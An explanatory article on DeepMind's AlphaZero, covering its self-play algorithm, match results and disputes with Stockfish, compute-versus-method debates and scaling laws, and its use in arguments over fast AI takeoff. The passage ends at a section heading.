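# The AlphaZero paper and its role in debates over fast AI progress

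## What did the AlphaZero paper show, and how does the algorithm work?

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, starting from the rules and no human games. DeepMind, a London AI company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, announced it in December 2017 in a preprint, a paper posted before peer review. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that one algorithm had beaten a leading specialised program in each of the three games. The final version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues), appeared in the journal *Science* a year later and reported repeat matches on a larger scale.

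People debating the pace of AI progress have since used the result to argue that more computing beats human knowledge, that AI could leap ahead suddenly, and that AI could improve itself. Many first made these arguments about AlphaGo Zero, a Go-only predecessor that DeepMind published a few weeks before AlphaZero, so it matters which program a writer means.

### From hand-built engines to AlphaZero

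For decades the strongest chess programs, or engines, had two parts: a search function that looked ahead through moves and replies, and an evaluation function that scored how good each position was. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces this design to a 1952 paper by the mathematician Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used the same design.

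Stockfish, a free program developed by volunteers, was a leading chess engine in 2017. It evaluated positions with a weighted sum of many handwritten features, including material, pawn structure, king safety and trapped pieces. It looked ahead using alpha-beta search, which assumes that each side plays its best move and skips any branch that provably cannot change the choice. Chess-specific shortcuts reduced the search further. One assumes that passing would be worse than the best available move, which is nearly always true. An opening book could supply the first moves, and a precomputed table gave perfect play once about six pieces remained.

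Shogi engines worked in much the same way. Go was harder, and Plaat recalls that Go programs had stayed around strong amateur level for years. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, helped a good deal by sampling promising lines of play many times instead of trying to examine every move. DeepMind's AlphaGo combined this search with neural networks and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human players, 4–1 in March 2016. Experts had expected this to take at least another ten years. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games, but AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017, learned only from self-play, generating its own training data by playing against itself.

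AlphaZero is AlphaGo Zero with the features specific to Go taken out. Silver and colleagues list these changes:

- AlphaGo Zero estimated the probability of winning, which is enough for Go, where every game has a winner. AlphaZero estimates the expected result, so that a draw can count as something between a win and a loss.
- A Go position stays equivalent under rotation and reflection, and AlphaGo Zero used this to make eight training examples out of each one. Pawns only move forward, so the trick fails in chess, and AlphaZero does not use it in any game.
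- AlphaGo Zero replaced its best player only when a new one beat it by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero keeps one network, updates it continually and always plays with the latest version.

The team also tuned nothing for each game except the learning-rate schedule and the amount of random noise that encourages exploration. It was not obvious that such similar settings would work across games, because DeepMind used a convolutional network, which applies the same local pattern-matching everywhere on the board. That suits Go, whose rules are the same at every point and concern neighbouring stones. It suits chess less well, since a queen can cross the whole board in one move and a pawn has special rights on particular rows.

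### How the training loop works

AlphaZero is built around a neural network, a function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, collectively written as θ. The network takes a board position s as input and has two outputs. The policy p is a list of probabilities, one for each move. The value v is a number between −1 and 1 that estimates the result of the game for the player to move. The parameters are random at the start, so both outputs are initially useless.

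Training repeats four steps.

1. **Search.** From the current position, AlphaZero runs a tree search of 800 simulations. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible moves until it reaches a position that the network has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to the running averages of all the moves on the way there.
2. **Move.** The share of simulations that went through each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. The program picks its move at random in proportion to π, and the search starts again for the other side.
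3. **Result.** When the game ends, the rules give its result z: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.
4. **Update.** The program adjusts θ so that, for positions from these games, v comes closer to z and p comes closer to π.

Inside the search, a simple rule decides which move each simulation follows. Silver and colleagues describe it in words: prefer moves with a low visit count, a high probability and a high value. As a formula, in the form that AlphaGo Zero used, the search picks the move a with the largest

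Q(s, a) + C · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a)).

Here Q(s, a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through the move, P(s, a) is the move's probability under the network's policy, N(s) is the number of simulations from this position so far, and N(s, a) is the number that chose this move. The constant C sets the weight given to exploration. Early on, the second term dominates and the search follows the network's policy. As more simulations choose a move, the denominator grows and the second term shrinks, so whether the search keeps choosing that move depends more on its average value.

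The update in step 4 minimises the loss function

l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖².

The first term is the squared error of the value. The second, the cross-entropy, is large when the policy gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. The third keeps the parameters small, which discourages the network from memorising particular games. (This small c has nothing to do with the C in the search rule.)

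In an invented example of how the loss works, a position has three legal moves, A, B and C. The network's policy, p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), favours A, and its value, v = 0.1, means a roughly even game. Of the 800 simulations, 200 go to A, 500 to B and 100 to C, so π = (0.25, 0.625, 0.125). The player whose turn it is goes on to win, so z = 1.

The value error is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy error, with natural logarithms, is −(0.25 log 0.5 + 0.625 log 0.3 + 0.125 log 0.2), or about 1.13. The update therefore pushes v up from 0.1 towards 1 and the probability of B up from 0.3 towards 0.625, and it pushes the probabilities of A and C down towards 0.25 and 0.125. Each change is small because a single update averages over 4,096 positions. If similar positions turn out to be lost as often as won, v settles near 0, whatever the result of this game. Even a perfect match between p and π would leave a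 policy error of about 0.90, so training can remove only about 0.23 of the 1.13.

B received so many simulations because looking ahead corrected the network's mistaken first guess. With the same numbers and the constant C set to 1, the exploration terms at the end of the search are about 0.07 for move A, 0.02 for move B and 0.06 for move C. Because B's term is the smallest, it gets the next visit only if the positions after it have averaged at least 0.05 better than those after A.

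The loop works because a search that starts from a mediocre policy still tends to find better moves than the policy would alone. Training then teaches the network to produce the search's answer immediately, so the next search starts from a better guess. The game results, z, keep training tied to actual outcomes because they come from the rules and not from the network.

In the preprint, Silver and colleagues also explain why a neural network might work better with Monte Carlo tree search than with alpha-beta search. The network's evaluations contain occasional large errors. Alpha-beta search picks the best reply at every level, so it tends to carry the largest error up to the top of the tree. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, so the errors partly cancel. The explanation is plausible, but they ran no experiment to isolate this effect.

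### What the *Science* paper reported

DeepMind tracked AlphaZero's progress during training with Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players' ratings. On the standard scale, a player rated 100 points higher is expected to score about 64% of the available points, counting a draw as half. In the *Science* version, AlphaZero passed Stockfish after 4 hours of training, passed Elmo, the 2017 computer shogi champion, after 2 hours, and passed AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 30 hours. All three figures come from games at one second per move.

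The "four hours" that newspapers repeated is how long the chess network trained before it drew level with Stockfish in very fast games. This is elapsed time, during which thousands of specialised chips played games in parallel. Full training took about 9 hours for chess, 12 hours for shogi and 13 days for Go. The full chess training included 44 million games, according to the preprint.

The fully trained networks then played matches at 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. In chess, AlphaZero won 155 games out of 1,000 against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 91.2% of its games against Elmo. In Go, it won 61% against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 700,000 steps, whereas DeepMind had trained its strongest version for 3.1 million. The Go match supports a narrower claim, which Silver and colleagues make, that a general method can match the performance of one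 that exploited the symmetries of the board.

In chess, AlphaZero won about 26 games for each one it lost, but 84% of the games were draws. Its overall score was therefore 57%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 50 Elo points. Draws are so common between strong chess engines that the Elo gap stays small even when one engine wins nearly all the decisive games.

AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million. It still beat Stockfish with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and it won 46% of its games against Elmo with a hundredth of Elmo's.

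### The preprint match and the objections to it

AlphaZero first became famous for the results in the preprint, not these. The two papers differ in ways that matter to anyone quoting their numbers.

| | 2017 preprint | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Main chess match, AlphaZero's result | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Thinking time | 1 minute for every move | 3 hours per game plus 15 seconds per move |
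| Stockfish's processors | 64 threads | 44 CPU cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's machine in the matches | 4 TPUs | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 CPU cores |
| Chips that trained the networks | 64 second-generation TPUs | 16 second-generation TPUs |
| Time to pass AlphaGo Lee in Go | 8 hours | 30 hours |
| Full training in Go | 34 hours | 13 days |

(A TPU, or tensor processing unit, is a Google chip for neural networks. A hash table is the memory in which an engine keeps positions it has already analysed.)

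Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, thought the 2017 score meant little. Illescas (2018) quotes his reasons in *The AI of Google Learns Chess and Defeats Stockfish*. Stockfish's developers had put much work into making it spend extra time at critical moments, which it couldn't do with a fixed minute per move. The Stockfish version was a year old, ran with far more search threads than anyone had properly tested, and had a hash table much too small for that many threads. Romstad expected many more draws under more normal conditions.

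In the Chess.com report *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura and Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival engine Komodo, objected that Stockfish had played without an opening book. Nakamura also compared the hardware to a Google supercomputer facing a laptop, in reactions that Doggers collected that same week in *AlphaZero Chess*.

The 2018 tests dealt with most of this. Stockfish could manage its own time, had a far larger hash table, and ran on the same number of cores as at the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the main tournament for engines. The main match still used the old version of Stockfish, but DeepMind added a match against the development version of 13 January 2018. According to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match*, also on Chess.com, DeepMind described the outcome as virtually identical to that of the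 main match. Another match gave Stockfish a strong opening book. Google DeepMind (2018) reported that AlphaZero won all these matches.

Romstad was right about the draws, though. Their share rose from 72% in the first match to 84% in the 1,000-game match, and AlphaZero's lead shrank from about 100 Elo points to about 50. DeepMind changed several conditions at once, so we can't tell how much of the drop each change caused. But the first match seems to have overstated AlphaZero's advantage, so the 1,000-game match is the better one to cite.

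The hardware objection is hard to settle. AlphaZero used a supercomputer only for training and played its matches on one machine. That machine was still much more powerful than Stockfish's, because Stockfish cannot use TPUs and AlphaZero's network would run slowly without them. The games in which AlphaZero had a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time are the best indirect evidence that its advantage did not depend on being modestly faster. DeepMind also ran every match itself and never released the program, so AlphaZero has no results from an open tournament.

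### What DeepMind built in

"No domain knowledge except the game rules" is accurate, but the rules do a lot of work. AlphaZero has a perfect simulator of each game. The search uses it to work out which position follows from each move, to recognise when a game is over and to score it. The network's input also carries information that the rules make relevant, such as castling rights and repeated positions. (DeepMind's later program MuZero learned without being given the rules for its look-ahead.)

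Human designers also supplied the search procedure, so AlphaZero did not discover for itself that looking ahead is useful, or how to do it. The preprint lists some smaller items they supplied: a network whose layout matches the grid of the board, exploration noise scaled to the typical number of legal moves, and a cap on the length of games. They gave the program nothing specific to playing well, so it had no human games, opening book, endgame tables or hand-written evaluation. It found the common human chess openings on its own during self-play.

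AlphaZero is a single algorithm, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game from random parameters, so nothing the chess network learned passed to the shogi network. All three games, chess, shogi and Go, also let both players see the whole board and end with an unambiguous result.

### How AlphaZero-style engines compare with Stockfish now

AlphaZero never played in public again, but in January 2018 volunteers started Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same principles. Supporters ran its self-play games on their home computers. Leela beat Stockfish in the Superfinal, the final match of TCEC, in 2019 and 2020.

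Stockfish was improving too, at first by the old methods. In the early 2020 notes for version 11, which still used a handcrafted evaluation, the Stockfish team put it 150 Elo points above the version that had lost to AlphaZero. That gap is larger than AlphaZero's lead in either match, so Stockfish had probably overtaken the 2017 and 2018 AlphaZero within about two years. However, an engine's gains against its own earlier versions often shrink against other opponents.

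Then, in August 2020, Stockfish began evaluating positions with a neural network small enough to run fast on an ordinary processor, and with version 16.1 the Stockfish team removed the handcrafted evaluation altogether. Stockfish has won every TCEC Superfinal since mid-2020. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* lists 36 wins, 43 draws and 21 losses for Stockfish in its 2025 match with Leela, a score of 57.5%. AlphaZero had scored almost exactly the same against Stockfish in the 1,000-game match, though TCEC's deliberately unbalanced openings produce more decisive games. In the 2026 season Leela missed the final, and Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, 59–41. Leela is still not far behind. In *TCEC S29 Superfinal*, a forum discussion of the Reckless match, Blass (2026) lists Leela's scores in its last six finals against Stockfish, which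 range from 41.5 to 48 out of 100.

Much of Stockfish's evaluation now comes from Leela, which learned through self-play, so Stockfish's success is not a victory of hand-built chess knowledge over self-play. The Stockfish team's notes for version 18 describe training on more than 100 billion positions of Leela's evaluation data. For version 19, released in September 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them. Stockfish has kept alpha-beta search, which has held up well, although AlphaZero's developers had hoped to show that it was not inherently superior.

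## Did AlphaZero succeed through computing power or through a better method?

AlphaZero needed both computing power and a better method. The two are hard to separate because the method's great strength is turning very large amounts of computing into better play. But researchers have since measured how much play improves with extra computing in board games, and how far better methods can reduce the computing needed.

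### What nine hours of training amounted to

DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to play AlphaZero's training games. The nine-hour chess run used 45,000 chip-hours, or about five years on one chip. The shogi run would have taken one chip about seven years, and the 13-day Go run in the *Science* paper nearly 180 years.

The chess network trained for 700,000 steps of 4,096 positions each, about 2.9 billion positions in all. They came from 44 million games, and a person playing ten games a day would need about 12,000 years to play that many. (The shogi run took 24 million games, and the preprint's Go run 21 million.)

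The preprint's figures also show that nearly all the hardware was used for search, which produced examples for the network to learn from. Dividing 45,000 chip-hours by 44 million games gives 3.7 seconds of chip time per game. Silver and colleagues report 40 milliseconds of thinking time per move, so that is enough for about 90 moves, counting both sides, which is a plausible length. Self-play therefore produced roughly 4 billion positions and, at 800 simulations each, about 3 trillion simulations. The chips that adjusted the network account for only about 1% of the chip-hours, although they were a newer and faster model.

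Self-play games don't depend on one another, so 50 chips could have played the same games in a little over five weeks, and the network would have learned the same chess from them. AlphaZero passed Stockfish in four hours partly because DeepMind had so many chips.

Training time in hours can be misleading, as the two published Go runs show. AlphaZero took almost four times as long to pass AlphaGo Lee in the *Science* version as in the preprint, but Silver and colleagues report that it needed 74,000 training steps instead of 165,000. The later run probably played more games per step.

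### The argument for computing power

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the amount used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero. Doubling every two years, the usual pace for computer hardware, would have given only a sevenfold increase. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero had among the highest estimates, and OpenAI called them the most visible public example of training on many chips in parallel.

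Training AlexNet took about 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. AlphaGo Zero took 300,000 times as much, or about 1,700 petaflop/s-days (1.5 × 10²³ operations). OpenAI aimed for estimates that were right within a factor of two or three. One of its methods multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the training time, then assumes the chips did useful work a third of the time. For AlphaZero's chess run, where each chip had a peak speed of 92 trillion operations per second, this method gives about 5 × 10²¹ operations, a thirtieth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

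Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, made the best-known general case for relying on computing power in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In his account, researchers build in what they know about a problem because it helps straight away. But as computing gets cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually overtake the hand-built ones, which by then have become too complicated to improve. His examples include chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He names search and learning as the two kinds of method that can use more computing power without limit, and AlphaZero combines them.

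AlphaZero fits this argument well, because it replaced decades of handwritten chess knowledge with a general method and a lot of hardware. But one successful large training run doesn't show how much computing the result required, and OpenAI's own post contains a counterexample. It lists the paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, at 0.089 petaflop/s-days. This is about a twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total, yet the transformer has mattered far more.

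### How much the method contributed

Learning chess by self-play was an old idea by 2017. Silver and colleagues list several earlier programs that tried it, including Giraffe, which reached international master level in 2015. (Its author, Matthew Lai, later worked on AlphaZero.) These programs combined what they had learned with alpha-beta search. Other chess programs used Monte Carlo tree search without a strong network and were much weaker than ordinary engines. AlphaZero's advance was to make the search and the network improve each other, on hardware that none of the earlier projects had.

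The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that DeepMind had overstated how little it built into its programs. He pointed out that the programs had not learned their tree search or convolutional layers from data. Marcus concluded that AI needs more built-in structure of the right kind, whereas many readers had drawn the opposite conclusion from the same programs.

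DeepMind's 2017 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo Zero supports the view that search was important. With search, the program had an Elo rating of 5,185. Without it, when the program simply played the move its network rated most probable, its rating was 3,055, lower than AlphaGo Lee's 3,739. According to the same paper, a newer type of network added more than 600 Elo points, and merging two separate networks into one added about 600 more.

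Marcus and Sutton disagree less about AlphaZero than they seem to. Marcus counts tree search as built-in structure, while Sutton counts it as a general way of using computing power, and it is both. AlphaZero's success counts against building in knowledge of chess, such as the value of a bishop, but it doesn't show that a program can do without a carefully designed procedure for learning and searching.

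Later work showed that much of the computing was unnecessary. OpenAI's *AI and Efficiency* (2020) estimated that AlphaZero reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute. In image recognition, where the record is longer, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold in seven years.

The programmer David Wu went further with KataGo, a Go program that he described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). It overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero for Go, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips. ELF had trained on about 2,000 for two weeks, so KataGo used roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

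Many of Wu's improvements would work in other games. For example, KataGo searches most moves only briefly and a random minority thoroughly. The brief searches let it finish more games, which help train the value output, and the thorough searches give the policy better examples to imitate.

Other improvements are specific to Go. KataGo also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end, so a finished game gives it hundreds of results to learn from instead of a single win or loss. When Wu removed either this group of targets or the inputs that describe Go tactics, training needed roughly 1.6 times as much compute. Human knowledge of Go still made training more efficient, even though AlphaZero had shown that a program could win without it.

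### What scaling laws for board games predict

Researchers estimate the effect of ten times more computing by training many systems of different sizes and fitting a curve, called a scaling law, to the results. They can't estimate it from a single system like AlphaZero.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained AlphaZero-style players of many sizes at Hex, a game in which each side tries to connect two opposite edges of the board. Hex works on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the difficulty as well as the compute. He used boards 3 to 9 cells wide, which are small enough for existing programs to play perfectly, so perfect play could serve as a fixed reference point for the ratings.

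For the best player at each level of compute, his results come to roughly

R = 500 · log₁₀ C − 420 · b + k.

Here R is the Elo rating, C is the training compute, b is the width of the board and k is a constant. The line rises from the rating of a player who moves at random to R = 0, which Jones set as the rating of perfect play.

Ten times more compute adds about 500 Elo points, and a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two games in three. Jones compares this to a contest in which each player draws random numbers in proportion to its compute, and the highest number wins. Making the board one cell wider multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. The pattern was regular enough for Jones to predict results on larger boards from experiments on smaller ones, which took less compute.

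He also found that a program trained with ten times more compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search during play to reach the same strength. Whether the extra training reduces total compute depends on how much the program will play, because it is trained once but searches at every move.

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Oren Neumann and Claudius Gros trained AlphaZero players at Connect Four and Pentago, two other small board games, and found similarly regular but slower improvement. For networks of the best size, the odds of winning grew as compute to the power of about 0.55. Doubling the compute therefore multiplies the odds by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, which gives a 59% chance of winning instead of Jones's two in three. Ten times more compute adds about 220 Elo points instead of 500.

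So more compute reliably produces stronger players, but the amount needed for a given improvement varies from game to game, and a scaling curve for Hex doesn't predict the amount for chess. Neumann and Gros also calculated that the best-known game-playing networks, including DeepMind's, were much too small for the compute used to train them. If that is right, DeepMind could have trained stronger players with the same compute, though this extrapolates a long way, from Connect Four to Go.

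The curves flatten for at least two reasons. One is perfect play, which more compute can't improve. The other is repetition in the data. In a 2024 follow-up, Neumann and Gros found games in which larger networks stopped improving or got worse. In these games the same endgame positions came up unusually often, and the larger networks learned them at the expense of the early positions that decided the result.

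### Compute and method in language models

Language models also follow scaling laws, but the comparison is limited because they first learn by predicting human text. With more compute, AlphaZero plays more games, which give it new training data that improves as its play does. During a language model's first stage of training, called pretraining, it can use more compute only if its developers find more text, reuse old text or make the model larger. Its scaling laws also usually describe errors in predicting text. Unlike Elo points, which convert into expected results by a fixed rule, these errors have no fixed rule linking them to useful abilities.

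To compare compute with method, researchers ask how much less training compute a later system needs to match an earlier one. This reduction is usually called algorithmic progress, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls a bit of a misnomer because better data also contributes. Data may even account for most of it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's public methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better models cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it about 44-fold in six years, which means efficiency a little less than doubled each year.

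Other estimates are much higher. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many tests on one scale of ability and found that efficiency improved about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a 16- to 60-fold yearly improvement for 2023–2025, compared with an older figure of threefold for 2012–2023. It is based on the cheapest models to reach a given ability and includes training after pretraining, while Patel and Han studied only pretraining, at a very small scale. The spread is not surprising, since these studies measure different things, but it means that no single number for "algorithmic progress" deserves much trust.

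Recent evidence from Anthropic favours method. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, who helped to establish scaling laws for language models in 2020, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. On the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the very largest models to have used more (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

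Still, 10²⁶ operations is less than 700 times OpenAI's estimate for AlphaGo Zero. Had the trend in *AI and compute* continued at tenfold a year, the largest runs would have grown a billionfold in those nine years. Starting from AlphaGo Zero makes the growth look small, however, because it used an exceptional amount of compute for 2017. 10²⁶ operations is about 13 million times the compute used for the first transformer. Language models did reach their current abilities through enormous growth in compute, but much of that growth came early. By outside estimates, GPT-4 already used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 2023.

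It may not be possible to divide the credit exactly, because some methods help much only at scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new network design saves 10% in a small training run and a factor of four in a run 100,000 times larger. A company without the compute for the larger run would hardly notice that the design was better. Finding such methods also takes compute, which is why Kaplan still calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, even as single training runs matter less. Likewise, the nine hours that DeepMind reported for chess exclude any compute it used in the experiments that led to AlphaZero.

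## Does AlphaZero show that AI could leap ahead suddenly?

AlphaZero is good evidence that AI can pass human ability in a narrow field within hours and keep improving. It is much weaker evidence that an AI with the full range of human abilities would leap ahead of everyone else. An argument for such a leap has to cover training speed, the lead over rivals and breadth of ability, and AlphaZero provides much stronger evidence on some of these than on others.

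### Yudkowsky's case from AlphaGo Zero

In 2008 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, who shared a blog, debated whether AI might go "foom", meaning that one AI system would very quickly surpass the abilities of the rest of the world. Scott Alexander summarises their positions in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky thought that once researchers built human-like AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it far past people in a few hours to a few years.

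Nine years later, Yudkowsky argued in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* that the new Go program supported his side. As he remembered the debate, Hanson had expected AI to depend on knowledge that accumulates slowly in each field. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go theory and played better without it. Hanson had also doubted that a system's architecture, or basic design, mattered much compared with specialised components. Yet DeepMind had made the program stronger while simplifying it, with one neural network instead of two and no handcrafted features.

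Yudkowsky also thought that Hanson's view left little room for one laboratory to pull far ahead, because Hanson expected that adapting AI to a new field would take parts from many companies. DeepMind had managed largely alone, though Yudkowsky allowed that Google's chips, which others could not buy, might be part of the reason. In two years, Go programs went from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that matches against people were pointless. Yudkowsky's main argument for foom had been that AI would improve itself, and this steep rise happened without any self-improvement.

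Eliezer Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo Zero was nowhere near a general AI and that Go is a closed system that allows self-play. He also said he had not predicted AlphaGo's speed of progress and would have lost money betting against it, because events had turned out even further from Robin Hanson's view than his own was.

Later events have supported his points about knowledge and simplicity more than his point about the lone laboratory. By 2019, Leela Chess Zero had beaten Stockfish and KataGo had overtaken Facebook's Go program, both without DeepMind's resources. DeepMind's lead lasted about two years at most before outsiders could do similar work cheaply.

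### Hanson's reply

Hanson agreed that an economy based on AI could grow faster than today's, but doubted that one small system could outgrow everybody else put together across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He pointed out that computer science has long produced simple general tools that outperform people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data, and he counted AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new one. But he argued that most real problems take complicated combinations of tools, and that the hard part is usually managing the complexity. In his view, finding one more tool is therefore weak evidence about whether a few simple tools will ever be enough.

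Hanson had made a related argument about earlier Go programs by comparing firms with nations. A single invention can transform one firm's product but has little effect on a nation's output, which combines many products. A Go program is about as narrow as a typical software product, while a human-level AI would need abilities as broad as a nation's. Hanson did not rule out foom. He asked those who took it more seriously to collect data on many software projects and show that some class of AI programs brought unusually large and general gains to small teams. Such data would be far better evidence than any one program, including AlphaZero.

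AlphaZero appeared a few weeks later and supported Yudkowsky on one point. Go programs had been fairly weak before DeepMind arrived, but chess and shogi already had very strong engines full of specialised knowledge, and the same general algorithm beat those too. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that accumulated knowledge of a field protects it from a newcomer.

AlphaZero does fit Hanson's description on breadth, though. The algorithm was general, but each trained network could play only one game. One reader of the 2017 exchange had suggested seeing AlphaGo Zero as a tool that can learn many tasks, but only one at a time, and the same is true of AlphaZero.

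Yudkowsky has since pointed to a better example of breadth, OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3. In a debate with Christiano, he listed GPT-3's generality among the things that Hanson's view had ruled out (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). GPT-3 could attempt a wide variety of tasks with a single network, which AlphaZero could not.

### Training curves and gaps between systems

The other person in that debate, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, had by then become the main defender of gradual progress. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. He argued that by the time anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, a slightly worse one will already have changed the world a great deal. He predicted that world output will double within some four-year period before it doubles within a single year.

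The label "slow takeoff" for this view can be misleading, since world output now takes about 25 years to double. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a scheme Nick Bostrom proposed in 2014, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes or days. Christiano's slow takeoff could easily count as moderate in Bostrom's scheme. According to Alexander, Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

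Christiano accepted that a machine-learning system can go from hopeless to excellent within days of training. He thought this was almost irrelevant to takeoff, because nobody competes against a half-trained network. The relevant comparison is between the finished system and the best one someone could have trained six months earlier.

AlphaZero improved rapidly during training, but it was only modestly better than the best existing chess player. Its network started with random parameters and became the best chess player in the world after nine hours of training. The previous best player was Stockfish, which AlphaZero led by only about 50 Elo points in their 1,000-game match.

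Yudkowsky replied that Christiano was assuming a smooth link between technology and its effects. He argued that an earlier system with 95% of the ideas might not have even 10% of the impact. He said AlphaGo added few new ideas to earlier AI but still broke the trend in Go. He also argued that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas had handled a tenth of its transactions a year earlier, and that a nuclear pile behaves very differently just above the critical point than just below it. In his view, people can always find precursors afterwards, but that doesn't make the event any less sudden for those living through it.

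This is a fair objection to the idea that jumps can't happen. But Christiano's question about the previous system has an answer for any particular technology, and he tried to work it out for Go.

### How far ahead of the trend was Go?

AI Impacts is a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. Its *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a discontinuity, or sudden jump, by how many years of earlier progress a single advance equals. The group found that jumps of more than about ten years are rare, and had verified around five at the time.

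Christiano made his estimate for Go in a September 2021 online conversation that he, Cotra and Yudkowsky later published. He called the program "AlphaZero" but linked to the AlphaGo Zero paper.

He began by counting in stones, the handicap that a weaker Go player receives. Programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and on this basis he guessed that DeepMind was five or six years ahead of schedule. Yudkowsky questioned the unit, and Christiano redid the sum in Elo points. He put the program about 3,200 points above the best one of 2012 and the earlier rate of progress at about 200 points a year:

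3,200 ÷ 200 = 16 years of progress.

Since only about five years had passed, this put DeepMind about 11 years ahead. Christiano subtracted at least two years because the program used more hardware during games, and a little more because self-play ratings exaggerate differences between very strong players. That left seven to nine years. In a later edit, he changed his best guess to ten years and agreed that this was a lot bigger than five.

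The answer doesn't depend much on the exact rate. Christiano cited DeepMind's figure of 230 Elo points per stone. At one stone a year, 3,200 points is about 14 years of progress, which is still nine years ahead before any deductions.

More importantly, the gain came in steps. DeepMind rated the version that beat Lee Sedol in March 2016 at 3,739 and the October 2017 version, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. So about 1,750 of the 3,200 points came by that match and about 1,450 after it. At the trend rate of 200 points a year, each step put Go roughly five years further ahead of the trend. Together they come close to the ten-year mark, but AI Impacts measures each advance separately, and neither step reaches the mark by itself.

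Yudkowsky worried that someone looking back could always find a measure that makes events seem predictable. He also doubted that the 2012 programs were as strong as people said, since their ratings might depend on special conditions such as timed matches. Christiano answered that he used "stone" only to mean a fixed Elo difference, and that his graph of earlier progress dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. They had agreed a week earlier that Elo becomes unreliable far above human level, so the estimate could be wrong by several years. Still, even Christiano, the leading gradualist, estimated a large jump.

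AlphaZero was only modestly stronger at Go than the version of AlphaGo Zero it played. Its 61% score corresponds to a lead of about 80 Elo points, and DeepMind had not trained that version of AlphaGo Zero to full strength. In a section called "Awesome AlphaZero", AI Impacts considers whether AlphaZero was instead a jump in the ability to play several games with the same system. This might be true, but AI Impacts asks whether anyone had cared enough about that ability to work on it, since the first serious attempt at something new can easily look like a leap. The group had not investigated the question, and it added that one jump among many areas of AI would not make jumps elsewhere much more likely.

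AI Impacts also said it would change its mind if recent AI made a substantial jump on a measure that people had already been trying to improve. Go comes closer to meeting this condition than playing several games does, because programmers had worked on Go for decades, though how hard they had worked is a separate question.

### Why chess moved less than Go

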